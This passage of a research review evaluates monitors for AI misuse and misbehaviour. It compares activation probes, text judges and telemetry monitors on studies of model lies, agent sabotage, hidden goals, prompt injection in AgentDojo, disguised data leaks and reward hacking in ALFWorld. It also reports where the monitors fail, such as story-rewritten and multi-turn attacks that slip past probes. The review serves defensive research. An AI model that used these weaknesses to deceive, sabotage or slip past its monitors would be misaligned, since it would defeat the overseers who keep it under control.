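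When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, it had a lower error than either part alone. It could also outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the accuracy gain is uncertain. The evidence that the cascade can match Flash at a much lower cost is stronger.

Sending still more requests to Flash eventually raised the error again. By this weighted measure, the probe was apparently more reliable than Flash on the requests where it was most confident. Results for separate kinds of request show where the two differed:

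| Test requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests, flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security requests, flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
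| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

These figures show that each monitor caught attacks that the other missed. Flash missed 8.7% of the jailbreak attacks and the probe missed 2.4%, so at least 6.3% of all jailbreak attacks got past Flash but not the probe. By the same reasoning, at least 21.8% of all story attacks got past the probe but not Flash.

This is better evidence that the two monitors make different mistakes than a rise in average AUROC would be, and it comes from a domain where harmless requests share a topic with harmful ones. But the monitors had different false-alarm rates, so the result doesn't show how much combining them would help at a fixed false-alarm rate. The test sets of harmless security requests were also small. The printed percentages are consistent with 149 short requests and 61 conversations. If those counts are right, the probe's advantage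 on conversations comes from five of them.

Like an escalation scheme based on drift, a cascade can miss cases that its language model would have caught. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while Flash missed 6%. If that probe scored the attacks below τ₁, the cascade would never send them to Flash. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring short window instead of averaging over the whole prompt, and it missed 3%.

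Google drew on the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Lie detectors with a strong text judge

A false answer can stay entirely on topic. If someone asks for the capital of Wyoming and a model answers "Laramie" instead of "Cheyenne", a drift score gives little evidence of the error, though any reader who knows the capital can see it. In July 2026 the research group EleutherAI entered a competition to detect such lies by models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Its retrospective gives results for a text-only detector and for a version that also used the models' internals.

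The text-only detector uses a much smaller language model as a judge. The judge first answers the user's question itself, without the monitored model's reply. It then lists the factual claims in that reply. Finally, it chooses between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel any preference for the first one. This procedure reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.758 for the organisers' text judge.

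The second version kept this judge and added two signals. One was a score based on the probabilities the monitored model gave to "yes" and "no" when prompted to assess its own reply as if auditing a conversation. The detector weighted this score and the judge's equally. The other signal was a linear activation probe, which the detector used only when a transcript included tool calls and the judge found no claims to check.

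| Test set and model | Text only | With internals |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |

AUROC rose by 0.019 on average but fell in one of the six cases. Improving the text procedure had raised the average by almost nine times as much. Balanced accuracy rose further, from 0.832 to 0.890, but it also depends on where each version placed its threshold, because the competition did not set a fixed false-alarm rate.

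Most of the gain probably came from the self-assessment, since the detector used the probe only in limited circumstances. An operator with access to the model's output probabilities can obtain the self-assessment without reading any intermediate layer. The result is therefore weak evidence for combining a text judge with an activation probe.

EleutherAI had good reason to limit the probe's role. It later tested five linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored deceptive replies significantly lower than honest ones on at least one. Averaging a judge's scores with those of a probe that ranks cases backwards can give worse results than using the judge alone.

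The text judge did better than EleutherAI expected, partly because it could estimate what the monitored model knew. To test this, the researchers collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one", which was a lie only for the first 60. Although the wording of the reply could not help them identify the lies, three judges reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

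Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from overlapping text, so they can often answer the same questions. A text monitor can therefore infer some facts about a model's internal state without seeing its activations.

This advantage may not carry over to other on-topic misuse. The competition's lies were mostly false claims about the world, which a judge can check against its own knowledge. A judge's general knowledge wouldn't include, for example, which clients of Voroshilov's simulated firm had consented to marketing.

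### Sabotage by agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained much larger probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They then used the probes to detect sabotage by agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs its system prompt also contained instructions for a hidden side task.

After each step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compute the probe's score once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", and use the difference:

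s = p(lie | "No.") − p(lie | "Yes.")

If the agent has sabotaged the task, "No." is the lie, so its score minus the score for "Yes." should be high. Subtracting the two scores helps remove the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both.

The text monitors were language models that rated how suspicious each step was on a scale from 0 to 100. The best text monitors were already strong, with AUROCs of 0.977 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.976 on BashArena. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, respectively.

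At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gap was sometimes much wider. When Qwen3.5-397B was the agent on SHADE-Arena, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage on, at least 25 percentage points more than a monitor using Kimi K3. This advantage did not hold for every agent. The next table shows the share of such steps flagged on SHADE-Arena by the best probe and by the best commercial model tested as a monitor, at a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

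| Agent | Best probe | Best commercial text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's conclusion that the probes outperformed every text monitor is therefore too strong. The comparison at a 1% false-alarm rate also penalised some commercial monitors for refusing to answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a refusal as maximum suspicion, and some monitors refused on more than 1% of innocent steps, so no threshold could bring their false-alarm rate down to 1%.

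The monitors' inputs also differed. The text monitors received the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The agent produced the activations after processing the system prompt, which included the instruction to carry out the side task. Some of the probe's advantage could come from that instruction. The instruction can't explain all of the advantage, because the harmless cases include steps from the same runs before the sabotage began, when the instruction was already in the prompt.

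Withholding the instruction from the monitor is reasonable if the instruction stands in for an unwritten goal that the agent acquired in training. But if an operator's monitor can read the system prompt, the comparison overstates what activations would add.

These figures compare the two kinds of monitor at matched false-alarm rates but don't measure how they perform together. If a probe flags 73% of the steps and a text monitor flags about 45%, the pair could flag anywhere from 73% to 100%, before any adjustment for extra false alarms.

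### Denials that look the same

Some labels depend on facts about the model that a text monitor doesn't have. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so a transcript without the model's reasoning was not enough to tell whether a denial was a lie.

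On five of the eight models, the probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROCs on the other three were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63. This is the clearest example of activations helping with cases that can't be decided from the visible text. The label depends on the model's training, which the transcript leaves out, so the result is consistent with the information ceiling.

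A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two answers gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An operator who can read output probabilities may therefore not need a probe for such cases, even if the model's written answer is a denial.

In another test, the probes detected false answers by Chinese models on politically sensitive subjects, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled these falsehoods by reading the answers, so the text was enough to identify them. Activations would help only an operator whose text monitors are censored in the same way.

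Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. They cite a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving in which probes failed to detect lies about hidden goals. Seven of the eight models above came from that study, so the new probes succeeded on most of the models where the earlier ones had failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite *AuditBench* (2026), in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audits models for hidden behaviour.

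As evidence in favour of probes, they cite *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), among other studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. A "black-to-white boost" is the improvement from giving a monitor access to a model's internals as well as its text. This is the right measure for judging a combination, but it depends on the text monitor used. EleutherAI's internal signals would have appeared far more valuable alongside the organisers' judge than alongside its own.

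### Detection before the model writes

A monitor that reads only the output can't detect misuse until the model produces that output. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether activations reveal earlier that an agent that has read a planted instruction is about to leak sensitive data in disguised form.

One experiment, on 126 scenarios, combined two activation scores and used no text signal. The score computed at the last input token, before the agent wrote anything, had an AUROC of 0.913, and the score computed while the agent wrote had an AUROC of 0.677. Combining them gave 0.918, a gain far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate (0.857 to 0.957).

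The early score could let an operator stop the agent before it sends anything. But a text monitor that reads the input could raise an alarm just as early, so activations give an earlier warning only than monitors that wait for the output. The output-only monitor here, which measured how predictable the text was to a language model, was also barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.518.

Revankar and colleagues tried to separate the text from the computation behind it. They trained a probe on activations recorded while a model wrote disguised or ordinary text, then used the same model as a static encoder of the finished text. The encoder's AUROC was 0.094 lower than the probe's. They conclude that the signal lies in the computation and not in the text.

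That conclusion is too strong. Because the tokens determine the activations, the static encoder must have received different text, or its classifier must have used the activations differently. If the encoder received only the finished output, its input did not include the writing model's instruction to disguise the data.

In another, more convincing control, Revankar and colleagues used 40 scenarios to predict whether the model would disguise the data itself or call a tool to do it. A classifier at the last input token scored perfectly at every layer, including the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. That vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, so the perfect score there could not reflect a plan.

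The prompts for the two behaviours had ended in different tokens. When the researchers matched the last token and the sensitive data, the AUROC at the embedding layer fell from 1.000 to 0.500. At later layers it still averaged 0.977, so those layers contained information about what the model would do next. Without the embedding-layer check, the researchers could have mistaken a difference in punctuation or wording for a signal of intent.

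The full monitor's false-alarm rate on harmless requests for similar text transformations also varied by model. It was 0% for Qwen 7B, 18.8% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Phi-3.5, so an operator would need to test each model separately.

### The missing test of drift scores

None of these experiments combines a probe with a drift score, and their aggregate results don't show which cases of on-topic misuse both would miss. The results with language models don't show whether this combination would help, because an operator might do just as well by replacing the drift score with the probe. The results for the prompted Gemma model in McKenzie and colleagues' study show that adding a weak score can also make detection worse.

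A researcher could run both monitors on matched pairs, record which harmful requests each monitor catches, and compare the combined monitors with the probe alone at the same total false-alarm rate. Repeating the test with a classifier trained on the same embeddings would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the readout.

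## Alarm performance in agents

A published detection rate at 1% false alarms often comes from a threshold chosen on the test cases, but an operator has to choose the threshold before deploying the monitor. Agents make this harder because they take many steps per task, and the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step.

### False alarms over a whole task

False alarms from one monitor add up over repeated steps just as they do from several monitors. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, of harmless ten-step tasks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao gives the same calculation for tasks of other lengths:

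| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, an operator running 1,000 harmless ten-step tasks a day would have about 401 of them interrupted. To interrupt only 5% of tasks, or 50 a day, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of harmless steps.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent, so the operator has to measure false alarms on whole tasks.

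### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

One simple way to set a threshold is to run the monitor on m harmless cases and use the highest score. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happen to score below t, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. To keep that risk at 5% or less, the operator needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

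That means at least 59 harmless cases. The same formula gives 29 cases for a 10% false-alarm rate and 299 for a 1% rate. The cases must be independent, so ten runs of the same task count as one, and they must resemble the tasks the monitor will handle later.

With more harmless cases, the operator can use a lower threshold with the same assurance. With 372, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for the 5% setting. The calculation limits only false alarms, so a monitor using the resulting threshold may still miss nearly all the misuse.

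### Text, activation and joint monitors in four settings

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks, two of which involve agents. For each task, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation probe and a joint monitor that combines their scores.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What the text monitor uses |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input is high-stakes, on data from McKenzie and colleagues' study | Word features |
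| Refusals | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse, before it writes anything | Word features and three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | Word features, tool details and three Qwen forecasts |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Similar features and forecasts |

Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases and kept them fixed for the test. The next table shows the detection rates for the first three settings, with the actual false-alarm rates in brackets. The actual false-alarm rates can differ from the intended 5% or 10%.

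| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs | Joint | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
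| Refusals | Joint | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo | Joint | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |

On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection by 26.5 percentage points at the 5% setting (95% confidence interval 15.3 to 42.7). At the 10% setting, the gain was 7.6 points, with an interval that included zero. On refusals, the gains were 10.6 points at the 5% setting and 4.1 points at the 10% setting, and both intervals were above zero.

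The text monitor for high-stakes inputs used only word features, which were also a weak baseline in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. The 26.5-point gain therefore doesn't show what activations would add to a good language-model judge. The forecasts make the refusal baseline stronger, but 207 of the 969 refusal requests in the test also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the gain at the 5% setting was still 8.3 points.

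To show that the two signals are complementary, the joint monitor must beat activations alone as well as text alone. On high-stakes inputs it did, catching 64% compared with 50% for activations alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. On refusals, it caught the same share as activations alone and raised slightly more false alarms, so an operator who could use the activation probe there would gain almost nothing by keeping the text monitor.

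The joint monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at the 5% setting they missed about 36% of high-stakes inputs and 28% of refusals. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor achieved this.

Gao also trained a refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after inspecting the test results, and a version for the 5% setting caught only 57.4%. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better training method.

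ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds, too few to set one for either false-alarm rate. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao could not set a threshold that met the rule. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

### Injected instructions in AgentDojo

In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent uses tools for everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Gao's monitors scored a Qwen2.5 7B agent after it received such a result and before its next action.

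The agent may obey an instruction in one run and ignore it in another, so Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as caught if the monitor flagged any run in which the agent obeyed, and as a false alarm if it flagged any run in which the agent did not. Of the 82 cases, 31 included both kinds of run, so they could count as both caught and false alarms.

At the 5% setting, the text and activation monitors each caught two of the 38 unsafe cases, and the joint monitor caught one. A second activation monitor, which averaged over all the tokens in the request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC compares individual runs while the detection rate counts cases. But an operator who chose this monitor for its AUROC would still have missed all 38 cases at this setting.

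The thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a result at least that high would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from the ones used to set the thresholds. The text and joint monitors caught the same 22 unsafe cases, so activations added nothing at this setting.

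At the 5% setting, all the detections came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from these tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on them and 2.7% overall. A monitor with an acceptable overall false-alarm rate can therefore have a much higher rate for one group of users.

The results are weak evidence about activation monitors in general. They cover one agent model, one layer and one kind of attack, and the 38 unsafe cases were fewer than the 40 Gao had required. They also depend on counting ten runs as one case. When Gao used only the first run, the text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and the joint monitor caught two, with no false alarms from either.

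### Reward hacking as a tendency and as an act

An agent can have a tendency to misbehave without acting on it, perhaps because it has no opportunity. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studied this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Wilhelm and Kao added actions such as "choose easy grader" and "claim task complete" to ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks.

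Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless data, reward-hacking data or a mixture of the two. Their monitor applies a linear classifier to sparse-autoencoder features. They trained the classifier to distinguish the version fine-tuned only on harmless data from the one fine-tuned only on reward-hacking data.

| Training data | Average activation score | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
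|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The paper also reports an overall exploit rate of 45% for Mix50. That rate probably counts each act twice, because the stated total of 184 exploits in 7,322 steps matches the figures in the table.

The version with the highest activation score chose the easy grader far less often than Mix50 did. Mix10 scored lower than the harmless version but exploited the environment more often. A high score therefore suggests a tendency learned in training, but it doesn't show whether the agent is about to act on it.

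Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict the agent's next action from the activation score, entropy (how uncertain the model is about its next token), and the decision context, such as the previous action and whether an exploit was available. The last column shows how many of the bad actions or exploits fell within the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk.

| Predicted action | Information used | AUROC | Caught in the riskiest 20% of steps |
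|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Activation score | 0.565 | 20% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 26% |
| Any bad action | Activations, entropy and context | 0.667 | 31% |
| Exploit | Activation score | 0.769 | 68% |
| Exploit | Activation score and entropy | 0.744 | 61% |
| Exploit | Activations, entropy and context | 0.756 | 60% |

"Any bad action" includes invalid and counterproductive moves. The activation score alone caught about as many bad actions as flagging steps at random would, and adding entropy and context clearly helped. For exploits, activations alone did best on both measures in the table. Adding entropy slightly improved Wilhelm and Kao's preferred measure, which gives more weight to alarm precision. The case for adding entropy and context is therefore stronger for detecting bad actions in general than for detecting reward hacking.

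About three quarters of the exploits came from Mix50. A classifier could therefore predict many of them by recognising which version was running, without learning when that version would use an exploit. The Llama versions never used one, so the results on exploits come mainly from Qwen.

Wilhelm and Kao also subtracted a reward-hacking direction from the activations while the agent worked. This reduced exploits in some of the mixed versions, but not under every condition. It gives some causal evidence about the direction, whereas Tatsat and Shater tested only how tool-risk features affected the monitor. However, the direction is a different readout from the classifier that produced the activation scores.

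### A telemetry monitor and a language-model judge

An operator who can't access activations can still record what an agent does. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor from these records, called telemetry. The telemetry includes an embedding of each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details such as the tool the agent called. The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step, and raises an alarm when its prediction errors accumulate. Like an embedding-similarity monitor, it compares each step with a reference, but its reference changes as the task proceeds.

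Dubey injected faults into live agents' runs and compared the monitor with a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases.

The monitor caught 66% to 86% of goal-drift cases in four of the five datasets that included them, but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. The comparison shows that the judge and monitor can make different mistakes, though it used a small set of artificial faults, none of which tests misuse itself.

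Combining monitors that make different mistakes doesn't guarantee better performance. Dubey also compared two telemetry monitors on 1,002 faults. One tracks the sequence of steps, and the other measures how unusual a step is without using the earlier ones.

| Result | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both monitors caught it | 372 |
| Only the sequence monitor caught it | 273 |
| Only the other monitor caught it | 57 |
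| Neither caught it | 300 |

Each monitor caught some faults that the other missed. But when Dubey trained a classifier to combine their scores, the classifier's detection rate did not exceed the better monitor's on any of the eight datasets, and was 14 percentage points lower on average. The combination was still useful when Dubey did not know in advance which monitor would suit a dataset, because each monitor did badly on some datasets.

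The telemetry monitor also needed training data from the system it would monitor. After training on a Qwen agent, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama agent doing the same tasks and flagged 75% of the successful runs. Retraining on successful Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. On AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another research group, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging at that rate would catch.

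Simple rules were more reliable than the telemetry monitor where Dubey could state what a correct result required. The rules recalculated a total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. On 120 runs collected after Dubey had fixed the rules, they caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs. On an earlier set of runs, the telemetry monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of successful runs.

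These checks also helped repair the errors. In the earlier set, Dubey returned each flagged run to a previous step and told the agent which check had failed. This raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. The method suits tasks whose results software can verify, but not open-ended judgements about whether a request is legitimate.

### Breaches that depend on missing facts

Some rules depend on facts that the agent never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which is a planning document that only human resources staff and managers may read. Nothing in the file's name or the tool's response shows this restriction, and the agent shares all three files.

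Wu and Gong call an action a policy-invisible violation when it fits the user's request and the visible conversation but breaks a rule because of a fact recorded elsewhere. Neither embedding similarity nor activation signals can reveal that fact, because it is missing from both the text and the activations. Voroshilov's mailing agent, by contrast, had the firm's conditions in its instructions.

Wu and Gong's benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. Wu and Gong had told the agents to be fast and avoid unnecessary questions, which may have raised these rates. Adding general company rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95% to 41% of risky cases, although the agents still didn't know which files or recipients the rules covered. So either the visible text contained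 some useful clues, or the rules made the agents more cautious.

Wu and Gong tested two ways to detect the violations. A check for words and patterns in the visible content caught 40% of them. A second check, with access to the company's records of documents, recipients and permissions, caught 88% and classified 93% of all cases correctly.

The visible-content check was simple, so a language-model judge might have done better. The check with company records worked under favourable conditions, because Wu and Gong created both a complete set of records and the rules for using them. A real company would have gaps in its records.

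### Keeping a probe accurate

A probe may need maintenance each time the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and left the probes unchanged through 12 model updates. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish safe from unsafe requests in XSTest. These percentages include many related tests, including the same probe design at several layers, so they don't give the chance that a new operator's probe will fail.

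AUROC could again understate the loss in detection. For high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median fall in detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 11.7 percentage points.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost AUROC. The information was therefore still in the activations, but the old probes no longer read it correctly. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels:

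1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models.
2. Learn a mapping from the new activations to the old ones.
3. Apply the old probe to the mapped activations.

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a fairly lenient standard. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. An operator would also need to keep a copy of the old model and check detection at the chosen false-alarm rate after the repair.

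Small numerical differences can change a probe's results even without an update. Software that runs a model often processes several requests together, and the number in each batch affects how the computer rounds calculations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested this effect on sentiment and spam probes in three models. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed between configurations.

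The effect was larger once the models began to write, because rounding sometimes changed which token they chose. With a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed at least one token in 25% of responses by the twentieth position. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of classifications changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched. The classifications therefore changed mostly because the text did, which would affect a text monitor too. A reviewer who reruns a request to investigate an alarm may get a different response and no alarm, so the operator should save the original text.

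David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typos can also lower the detection rate of a probe that reads a single token, even when its AUROC hardly changes.
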